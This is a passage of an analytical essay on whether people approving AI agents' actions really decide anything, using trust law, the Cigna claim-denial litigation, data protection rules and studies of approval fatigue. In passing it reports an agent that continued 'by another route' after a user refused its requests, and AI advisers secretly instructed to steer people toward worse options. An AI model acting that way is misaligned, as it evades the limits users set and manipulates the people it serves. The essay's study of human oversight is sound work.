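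The housing employee should pass the file to a colleague even if they have no such scheme in mind and the notice is entirely justified. The alternative is to let them decide and ask afterwards whether an employee without a sister on the list would have done the same, which is roughly how the Bermudian court treated the protector who was also the principal beneficiary. But that inquiry takes far more work than a transfer, and it couldn't begin until the tenant learned about the sister. *Rukhadze* supports the stricter approach for a similar reason, which is that a rule that depends on what would have happened anyway benefits people who are good at explaining themselves. The employee should also transfer the file if the tenant is their cousin, since a refusal can be as self-interested as an approval.

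The association can catch some of these cases by asking staff to declare relatives who are tenants or applicants, and routing those files elsewhere before anyone opens them. The programmer usually has no colleague to pass the decision to. That doesn't matter when only the programmer's own computer is at stake, because gaining from one's own files is not a conflict. It matters more if an open-source project pays a bounty for each accepted fix and the agent proposes to submit one, because the programmer then has a reason to approve a poor fix. But the project's maintainers know about the bounty they offered, and they can still reject the code.

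## What makes an approval a real decision and not a rubber stamp

The duties discussed so far assume that the approver decides something. But an employee can pass every conflicted file to a colleague, favour nobody, and still approve the remaining notices without reading them. Trust lawyers would say this employee has not given the notices genuine consideration.

### What genuine consideration involves

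Approvers genuinely consider a proposal only if they know they have a choice, have the information that matters, think about the proposal and are free to refuse. Each of these conditions can fail on its own. A new employee may read the notice closely but believe that the approve button only confirms receipt. Someone who sees only the agent's summary may think hard about the wrong facts. An employee with the whole file open may not be paying attention, and one who has found a mistake in it may expect to lose their job for saying so.

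The decision also has to be the approver's own. Briggs and Richards quote Birt's description of consent in *Piedmont* as "a separate decision on the part of the protector". An approver who consents because they assume the agent had good grounds for choosing this tenant has not made a separate decision.

Rubber-stamping means approving an action without separately deciding whether it should go ahead. It is easy to confuse with ordinary agreement. An employee who reads the file, looks for a reason to refuse and finds none has made a decision, even if they have agreed with the agent every day for a month.

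Nobody can check everything, so a person can rely on others and still make a real decision. The employee may accept the agent's total for the arrears if the association has tested its arithmetic and nothing in the file looks odd. They still have to decide what to do about the arrears. If they also accept the agent's opinion that eviction is right, without looking at anything else, they have left themselves nothing to decide. That opinion also counts for little as advice, because the agent is judging its own proposal.

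An approver acting under dictation may know the file well and think the notice is wrong, but approves it because a manager wants the case closed. Fiduciary protectors have no manager, so they breach their duty if they let a settlor or anyone else decide for them. In an office, the manager may be entitled to make the decision. If so, the record should name the manager as the decision-maker, and the association should not present the employee's approval as an independent check.

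When a reviewer delegates approvals, someone still decides, but it is the wrong person. An employee who asks a friend in another department to work through the queue may get 200 careful decisions from someone the association never chose for the job.

### Trustees who signed whatever they were given

The standard English example of rubber-stamping is *Turner v Turner* (1983). For years, the trustees of a family settlement signed every document the solicitors put in front of them. According to the catchwords in ICLR's *Turner v Turner*, the official law report, they exercised their power at the settlor's direction without first reading or understanding the documents. Three of the documents were deeds that purported to exercise their power over the trust property.

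The judge, Mervyn Davies, found that the trustees did not know they had any discretion while the settlor was alive. "They merely signed when requested," he said. They had a duty to consider before using the power, but they signed without making any decision. He therefore treated the deeds as void, rather than as poorly considered decisions that stood until a court set them aside.

The trustees seem to have been cooperative people who misunderstood their job, and that was enough for the court to set aside the deeds, though nothing in the judgment suggests they were dishonest. The paperwork was in order, but the signatures didn't show that the trustees had made a decision. A deployer can put its staff in the same position by giving them a button marked "continue" and never explaining that they may say no.

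*Turner* is less helpful in closer cases. Davies limited his conclusion to clear cases where trustees "never applied their minds at all", and an employee who glances at a notice for twenty seconds has applied their mind a little. He also relied on a fiduciary's duty to consider. But even an approver who owes the tenant no loyalty is there to make a decision, because a deployer has no reason to require consent from someone who does not know they are giving it.

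In *SEC v Wyly*, a 2014 case in a federal court in New York, the trustees knew they had discretion. Sam and Charles Wyly had put large holdings into trusts in the Isle of Man. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American securities regulator, sued the brothers over their secret trading through those trusts, and a jury found them liable for fraud. Professional trustees had the formal power to make decisions, but they routinely carried out wishes that the family sent through the trusts' protectors, some of whom worked for the family. When deciding how much the brothers should repay, Judge Shira Scheindlin concluded that they had kept control, and she treated the trusts as theirs for tax purposes.

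The evidence against the Wyly trustees was a pattern of compliance over many years. No single act of compliance would have been enough, because trustees ought to listen to a family and should agree to sensible requests. The protectors' conduct is just as relevant to AI approvers, because their job was to check the trustees and they had come to pass instructions to them. A housing employee could end up in the same position by telling the agent which notices the manager would like to see and then approving them.

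### The Cigna litigation

At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, software allegedly chose what doctors signed, which it had not done in either of the trustee cases. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reports that the company built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor told the reporters. Internal documents indicated that over two months in 2022 the doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

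Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The housing employee's two and a quarter minutes is more than a hundred times as long. But the 1.2 seconds is an average, and the patients who later sued alleged that the doctors signed off denials in batches of hundreds or thousands. A doctor could in principle think carefully about whether a test is ever justified for a given diagnosis, then apply the answer to a whole batch. That would be a real decision about a rule, though not about any patient. One rejected claim was for a $350 vitamin D test, ordered by a doctor who suspected that a deficiency was causing the patient's bone pain. The test confirmed the deficiency. A Cigna doctor signed the letter refusing payment, which said the test was not medically necessary.

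Cigna disputes this account. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that the company called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how the PxDx system works and when the company uses it. In its formal answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law.

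Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v Cigna*. The main ruling so far is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The patients' insurance policies allegedly promised that a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument, holding that the plain language of the plan did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

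Drozd therefore let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty go ahead. He also allowed a claim under a California statute that lets only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. He added that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

The patients lost on other points. Drozd dismissed all their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not pursue the claims about PxDx because a Cigna medical officer stated that the system had not handled their cases, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but said he learned what the company was doing only from the 2023 article.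 Affected people may find it very hard to discover whether a person considered their case, even when a letter names the software.

By August 2026 only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as plaintiffs. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides told the court that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to apply to represent everyone affected. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

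The ruling is useful for approvers, but it has limits. Cigna did not dispute that it was a fiduciary under the benefits statute, so Drozd did not have to decide whether the doctors themselves owed the patients anything. His reasoning also depended on a promise in the policies and a rule in a statute. Tenants whose housing association tells them that a member of staff decides every case could make a similar argument about staff who click through a queue, but without such a promise they would need another source for the duty.

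*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), a second report on Cigna, concerns the freedom to refuse. Debby Day, a former medical director, describes catching errors in files that the company's nurses had prepared. One nurse had listed the mother as the patient when a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, a mistake that would almost certainly have led to a denial. Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on cases. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," Day said. She says her bosses put her on a performance plan and warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal.

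This is one doctor's account of her employer. If it is accurate, Day had the authority, training and files she needed to disagree well, but using them would have endangered her job. An approver who may refuse any notice but must clear 200 a day is in much the same position, because finding a reason to refuse takes time.

### Statutory tests of human involvement

A trust court asks whether the person who signed made a decision, while a data protection regulator asks whether the decision was automated, because people have extra rights if it was. A rubber-stamped decision is not necessarily void under data protection law, but the organisation may not be able to avoid those rights by pointing to the person who approved it.

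Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) lists the article among the rules that apply to recruitment agents, which rank candidates and draft rejection emails. An agent that selects tenants for eviction raises the same issue.

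Under European regulators' guidance, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to press a button, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The guidance requires more than a token gesture and says that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, Article 22 doesn't cover the notices if a housing employee reads the files and can refuse to approve them, but it does if the employee approves them all unread.

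The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It argued that it made no decisions, since the banks that bought its scores decided whom to lend to. But a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise people could lose legal protection when one company produces the score and another acts on it.

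At the association, the agent's proposal might correspond to the score in *SCHUFA*, and the employee to the bank. If nearly every proposal becomes a notice because the employee relies on the agent's assessment, a tenant could argue that the proposal is already the decision. That argument may fail, because *SCHUFA* concerned two separate companies, whereas an association can be asked directly what its own employee did. "Draws strongly" is also hard to apply to careful employees, because one who checks each file and almost always agrees with a good agent has nearly the same approval rate as one who checks nothing.

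For an English association, the relevant law is now the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in the United Kingdom. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The words "in the taking of the decision" seem to exclude a manager who wrote the arrears policy last year or who looks over a sample next month. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate things like a person's finances or reliability. An agent that predicts which tenants will never catch up does far more profiling than one that adds up missed payments, so the employee would have to contribute more to the decision.

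The Act does not define "meaningful" any further. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has long advised that reviewers should play an active part, weigh the recommendation against other information and have the authority and competence to go against it. The employee who works through the files probably meets this standard, but the one who approves 200 notices before lunch does not. An employee who reads only the agent's summary is a harder case, because they may be attentive and able to refuse but have nothing to weigh the summary against. If the employee's involvement is not meaningful, the association must tell tenants about the automated decision, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result.

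California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed test of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in important matters, including housing. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have "the authority to make or change the decision". The employee who sees only a summary would probably fail, because the rest of the file is relevant. Businesses already using such technology for important decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules bind for-profit businesses above a certain size, so they would cover a large commercial landlord but not ordinarily a non-profit association.

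These laws ask for much the same things as the trust cases, and California's covers understanding, information, thought and authority almost one by one. None of the tests mentions what happens to reviewers who use their authority. Day could have passed the Californian test on paper, although a regulator who knew about her performance plan might doubt that the authority was real. (The EU's AI Act has separate oversight duties, which fall on organisations.)

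### Handing the decision to an automated checker

An employee with too many notices may want a second AI system to go through them first. In English trust law, a person entrusted with a discretion may not delegate it by default, because whoever granted it chose that person's judgement. Brown (2025), in *AI and trusteeship*, explains that this rule was once rigid, but the Trustee Act 2000 now lets trustees delegate certain functions, such as managing investments, to agents. The Act still reserves to trustees decisions about whether and how to distribute the trust's property, which is the kind of decision that protectors' vetoes most often cover.

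Brown would let AI do operational work for trustees, such as keeping records and monitoring markets, but not exercise a discretion. One reason is that a delegate is expected in law to be a legal person who can bear responsibility. Another is that Brown thinks AI lacks the judgement to decide, for example, when to refuse the highest offer for trust property. Trustees must normally get the best price, but *Buttle v Saunders* (1950) recognised that they may sometimes have good reason to accept less, and Brown suggests that the higher bidder might be in financial difficulty. The objection about judgement is weak, since current models can easily spot a bidder's debts in the papers and suggest caution. The objection about responsibility is harder to answer, because nobody can sue or discipline an AI checker that clears a wrongful notice.

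Brown also discusses Anselmo Reyes's proposal that AI could serve as a trustee, with human "protectors" to assist it. The housing association's arrangement is very similar. Brown objects that the AI would still have no legal personality and that such devices do not relieve trustees of their accountability. A rubber-stamping protector would strengthen the objection, because the trust would then have no human decision-maker.

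Whether a checker breaks the rule against delegation depends on what it does with the notices. If it returns a notice because a warning letter is missing, it has not approved anything, and the tenant is no worse off. If it highlights a letter from the benefits office, it has given the employee useful information. The problem arises when it approves the notices it classifies as routine and sends the employee only the rest.

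If the association chose that design, it has decided that some notices do not need a person's approval. It set up the approval step and can narrow it, subject to the laws on automated decisions, but it cannot fairly tell those tenants that a member of staff approved their notices. An employee who sets up the same design alone, say by connecting an AI tool to the approve button, clearly breaches their duty, because the association entrusted the decision to them and has not agreed to the change. The tool might catch more errors than the employee would, which is a good reason to propose it to the association.

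A programmer may let a model check commands that affect only their own computer, because the power to approve those commands is theirs. But a programmer who has promised a shared project that a person will review every change breaks that promise if only a model inspects another model's work.

### Deciding a whole class of actions in advance

Trustees generally may not commit in advance to how they will use a discretion, because they could not then respond to the facts when the time came. Protectors who want to give standing approval to a whole class of decisions therefore need authority from the deed, which the Bermudian protectors had. In that case Brian Green, for the A branch, suggested that protectors might sensibly waive consent when a matter was urgent or repeated something they had already agreed to, but Briggs and Richards did not find the examples persuasive in that dispute.

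Repetition is a better reason than urgency for a person to approve an AI agent's action without reviewing it individually. Someone who has thought properly about one action has in effect thought about the next if nothing relevant has changed, whereas urgency is only a reason to answer quickly. A standing approval can therefore be a real decision when the approver understands which actions it covers and the next one is unlikely to include anything that would change the answer.

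A programmer who lets the agent run the project's tests without asking will usually meet this condition, and so will a housing employee who lets it send a polite first reminder about late rent. Letting it send eviction notices without asking does not meet the condition, even if every household owes the same amount, because one household may be waiting for a benefit payment and another may include someone just out of hospital.

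An approval that was sound when given can also become unsafe as circumstances change. A command that was harmless in a folder of practice files can do damage once the folder holds customers' records. Approvers can also forget what they have allowed, and a programmer who no longer remembers what the agent may do without asking is not deciding about it. Approvers should therefore be able to see which standing approvals are in force and withdraw them, and ideally these approvals should expire.

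### Time, refusals and reasons as evidence

Nobody can observe an approver's thoughts, so an association, a regulator or a court has to infer from indirect evidence whether they made a decision. Software records how long each case stayed open, and a very short time is a strong sign that they didn't. An employee who approves fifty notices in a minute can't have read them all.

Longer times show much less. An employee can leave a file open without reading it, and with a minimum viewing time people only learn to wait. A short time can also be innocent if the employee discussed the case with a colleague that morning or the notice had an obvious defect. Measuring time can even make reviews less careful. Cigna could have used its records of how long doctors spent on cases to find those who were too quick to be careful, but by Day's account her managers used speed as a target.

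Refusal rates are more informative over many cases than over a few. Suppose one notice in a hundred has a fault that a careful reader would catch. A day's 200 notices would include two faulty ones on average, but about 13 per cent of days would have none, so a single day without refusals means little. Over a five-day week of 1,000 notices, the chance of no faulty notice is about one in 23,000, so an employee who refuses nothing all week is almost certainly missing faults.

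The calculation works only if the association knows roughly how often the agent makes mistakes, which it can estimate by having someone recheck a sample thoroughly. If the agent is excellent, a careful employee will hardly ever refuse. Formal refusals can also be rare because approver and proposer settle problems beforehand, as Birt encouraged protectors and trustees to do. And a high refusal rate is no proof of care. An employee who refused ten of the week's notices at random would match a diligent colleague's statistics while letting nearly all of the ten faulty notices through. The association should therefore check which notices the employee refused, as well as how many. (Experiments that plant known errors can measure this directly.)

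Written reasons come closest to showing that an approver thought about the decision, and they help anyone who reviews it later. English trustees do not generally have to disclose their reasons to beneficiaries, as Brown notes, but a deployer can require its approvers to write theirs down. But reasons are easy to fake. "File reviewed, notice appropriate" fits every case in the queue, and an employee can ask an AI model for a longer version that mentions the tenant by name. A reason is more convincing if it includes something the agent's summary left out, such as a phone call or a date that did not match. Even a genuine reason may be one the employee looked for only after clicking approve.

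The trustees in *Turner* had signed formal deeds, and only evidence of what they had known and read showed that they had made no decision. A manager could also test an approval by picking a notice the same afternoon and asking the employee who approved it what would have made them refuse. A tenant's case might reach court six months and some 25,000 notices later. Few people could fairly be expected to answer that question by then, so a poor memory would prove very little.

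## How well human approvers perform

A duty to think about every notice is reasonable only if people can do it. Much of the evidence on this comes from programming, where software companies can record how users answer thousands of approval prompts.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct test of human approvers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an AI agent, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

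Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The company's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk, but people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may also partly reflect which testers were still answering prompts by then, since those who got through 50 may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also had a product to support, and published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. But even if the true rate were three times as high, approvers would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

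### What users approve in ordinary work

Anthropic's users approve 97 per cent of single permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans of work that the agent presents for approval. The 97 per cent figure means little on its own, because most commands are harmless.

Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger. For example, a programmer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library. Still, the contrast shows that users of this tool are willing to disagree with the agent when it gives them something they can form an opinion about.

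Many users have also stopped answering individual requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent allow every shell command, and another 43 per cent have rules that amount to nearly the same thing, such as one that allows any Python program. About 62 per cent had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

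*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Such approval could also reflect careful decisions by people who know their own computers. One interviewee in the study had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit.

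*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the software was approving actions automatically, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Because all 290 reports describe something going wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval is harmless.

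### Fatigue, automation bias and loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues use "approval fatigue" to mean that people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring is a related problem in which people are more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own.

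Fatigue and automation bias call for different remedies. A break may relieve fatigue, but automation bias can affect even an approver's first decision of the day. In Anthropic's study, even the testers who saw the dangerous command early missed it about five times in six. If fresh approvers perform that way, rest breaks alone would not prevent most of the misses.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that approvers get worse at the job over months and years. They build on an observation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its human operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. If an employee who learned to recognize bad eviction notices by drafting them for ten years is replaced by someone who has only approved an agent's drafts, the replacement may never learn to recognize them.

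The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Its reply is that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long task that the user has to keep in mind. This explains why adapting would be harder, but doesn't show that people won't manage it. The paper is a position paper that draws on research into aviation, essay writing and other work with automated systems, and it doesn't follow a group of approvers over several years. The loss of skill is therefore a plausible prediction, but less well supported than the fatigue.

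They add that bad approvals could make the agent worse. Developers often treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on them. If tired approvers accept proposals that sound confident and are easy to skim, training will produce more of them.

### Rare dangers and uninformative prompts

People do much better when they expect threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed about a third of the threats on average, whereas Anthropic's testers had missed more than six in seven.

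About 34 per cent of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew they were looking for them. In a real office, threats are rare, and an approver has to find them without holding up everything else. In the game, 35.2 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 20.8 per cent did so without blocking more than a fifth of the safe commands.

The information in the prompt also affects how well approvers perform. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each decide on 12 proposals about email, documents and purchasing. Half of the proposals broke an instruction the user had given. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nobody could tell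 from the request alone that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
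| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from arranging those facts around the consequence could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory because they had not registered it in advance. People with the best display still approved nearly a quarter of the proposals they should have refused.

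Commercial products mostly use something closer to the top row. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent security, found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, the format from which the person learns least. The housing employee's screen is somewhat better because it includes a summary and the draft notice. It would be better still if it showed that the tenant is waiting for a benefits payment that would clear the debt, and linked to the letter.

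### Email, travel and purchases

People without a technical background seem to do better than the coding testers when the actions are familiar, though the comparison is rough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, a trip and some shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

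Participants who decided on every action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven actions. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each. Some of the actions they allowed were hardly mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the agent telephone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Approving a wrongful eviction notice would be a mistake, and eight seconds would not be enough to find the error in one.

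A second group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who decided case by case. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so reckless rules were not the main cause. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw every action. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan treats this comparison cautiously, because the participants' own rules determined which requests they saw.

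All the groups felt about equally in control, which should worry a deployer that plans to check its approval process by asking the approvers how well it works. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some of the advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers multiplied the odds that participants would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight, yet at least 78 per cent of participants in the financial scenarios still called them helpful.

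### Experts who followed a coin flip

These experiments mostly concern actions that someone can classify as right or wrong. Many approvals instead require judgements on which reasonable people differ, such as whether to give a tenant another month. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how experts make such judgements with an agent's help.

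Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to estimate a policy's effects, took part in the study. Each worked with Anthropic's coding agent to find out whether an advisory programme had made a fictional cooperative's farms more productive, then recommended expanding or ending it. The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible answers, such as whether to measure output per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and give way if the data clearly supported the other answer. Participants did not know that it had been assigned a side.

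People in the trial chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The agent's preference for an option made them 72 percentage points more likely to choose it. If nobody chose an option to defy the agent, about seven in ten of these decisions would have gone the other way had the coin toss made the agent favour the other option. Experience did not reliably protect people from this influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

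The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. The agent's assigned leaning raised the share choosing its side by 17 points, but with a p-value of 0.069, the trial could not rule out chance by the usual standard. In an exploratory analysis, however, the leanings on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more popular one. An agent may therefore be able to settle a recommendation through the steps that lead up to it.

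KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration is a weaker safeguard against choosing an analysis after seeing the results. This matters little for an effect of 72 points and more for the borderline results. The trial also used a single task with invented data, and the participants knew the method but not farming. The agent was unusual because it was instructed to take a side, but agents without such instructions also favour some options. In a check with no assigned leaning, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

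Following the agent was reasonable. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55 per cent of the analyses done without the agent and 6 per cent of those done with it. Experts who relied on it probably produced better work, but used less of their own judgement.

### Why good reasons may prove little

When participants explained their choices after the task, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

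This is a problem for anyone who relies on written reasons to show that an approver made their own decision. A manager can easily spot a lazy reason such as "file reviewed", but would have had no cause to suspect the reasons in this trial, which came from qualified people and drew on honest arguments for a defensible choice. Yet most of the choices they justified depended on a coin toss. If an employee would have written an equally good reason for the opposite decision had the agent proposed it, the reason shows that they understood the agent's case, but not that they tested it.

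Judges adopt lawyers' arguments every day without being accused of rubber-stamping, but they normally hear from both sides. In the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and KIberblick reports that in 39 per cent of decisions the participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The housing employee similarly hears the agent's case for the notice and no case for the tenant.

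Asking people how much they relied on AI would not help much. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes from the trial that such self-reports don't give a complete picture of AI's influence. The participants may have been sincere, since people naturally come to think of an argument they find convincing as their own.

Reasons that rest on something the agent never knew are still good evidence. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. An employee could look at the rent account and the letters, write "wait a month", and only then open the draft notice. If they then approved it, the record would at least show that they had changed their mind. This takes longer than reading a summary, and the employee has very little time.

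### Fifty harmful notices a year

Suppose the employee receives 200 notices a day, or 50,000 over a year of 250 working days. If one in 1,000 would do serious harm, for example by starting to evict a family that owes nothing, the employee would receive 50 harmful notices a year, or about one a week.

If the employee catches them at the 13.6 per cent rate from Anthropic's study, they will stop about seven and approve 43. At the rate for testers who had already answered many prompts, they would stop two or three. Housing work differs from coding, and someone who knows it well might do far better. Still, a person at the end of the process can leave most of the harm in place while the association believes that somebody has checked everything.

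If the employee matched the users of the best display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, he or she would stop about 38 of the 50 harmful notices. But those users also rejected 14 per cent of the legitimate proposals. Because nearly all the notices in the queue are sound, the employee would refuse about 7,100 good ones a year, or 28 a day. No association would tolerate that, and the employee would soon learn to refuse less often, probably missing more of the harmful notices as a result.

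Reading more slowly helps only up to a point. Spending two minutes on each notice takes six hours and forty minutes a day, which leaves fifty minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day for breaks, telephone calls and writing down the reasons for refusals. The schedule also depends on the employee being as alert for the last notice as for the first, which is doubtful given the fall from 17 to 5 per cent.

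### Whether there can be a duty that nobody can meet

Philosophers often hold that "ought" implies "can": nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. If the employee can't genuinely consider 200 notices a day, it seems they have no duty to do so. Blaming them for the 43 harmful notices would be unfair. The duty would also give no guidance, because everybody would break it all day.

This argument is too quick, because poor results don't prove that approvers are unable to genuinely consider a proposal. In law, genuine consideration requires an approver to think about the proposal, and someone can think carefully and still be wrong. Some of the 910 testers who approved the dangerous command may have read it and misjudged it, while many may never have read it. The experiment recorded only their answers, so it doesn't show that they were unable to read the command.

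Approvers' inability to review proposals properly also depends on their working conditions. Approvers who see only a bare description approve 55 per cent of unsafe proposals, while similar approvers approve far fewer when the screen shows the relevant facts. An employee can consider 40 notices but not 200. The duty is therefore impossible to meet because of a staffing decision, and whoever made it could have chosen differently.

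People can also have a duty not to put themselves in a position where they will fail. We blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel for setting out exhausted, even though nobody can steer while asleep. Similarly, a trust company with one employee should not agree to act as protector for 5,000 families. If it does, "nobody could have read all the papers" is a poor answer to a complaint.

This reply is convincing for a professional protector who can decline the appointment. It is harsher on an employee who needs the wage and may have accepted the job when the queue was 40 notices long. A duty to resign would be simple to state, but it would cost them that wage, and the association would probably replace them with someone who clicks through notices faster. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without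 giving them the agency to prevent it. They say an overseer must understand when to step in and have enough control to do so. An employee who may refuse a notice but has no say over the size of the queue has only part of that control.

Even this employee can tell the association that they are unable to review the queue properly, decline to mark unopened files as reviewed, and spend the time they have on the cases that look worst. A duty to do these things is fair and meaningful, because it asks only for honesty and reasonable effort. The association can provide the rest of what the tenants need, since it decides how many notices reach each person and what that person sees. Whether the association should also pay when an approval goes wrong is a separate question.

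### Fewer and larger decisions

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to have people approve plans instead of single steps. Users are much more willing to reject a plan than a single step, which is the best sign that this might work. A plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, and users usually see it before they have answered many other prompts. A plan also makes it easier to notice when several harmless-looking steps add up to something the user forbade.

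An agent may depart from its plan when something fails, so a programmer who approves a plan still needs to hear about any departure with serious consequences. Yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would go on to do. Nobody has shown that the 39 per cent of plans that users reject include the dangerous ones.

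The housing association cannot group 200 notices into one larger decision, as an approver might with 200 coding steps that serve a single purpose, because each notice concerns a different family. Approving them as a batch would repeat what Cigna's doctors allegedly did. The association has to give the employee fewer notices and more time for each. Reviewing 40 notices at ten minutes each takes the same 400 minutes as reviewing 200 at two minutes each, and ten minutes is enough to read the correspondence and perhaps make a call. If a person must decide all 200 at that pace, the association needs five approvers.

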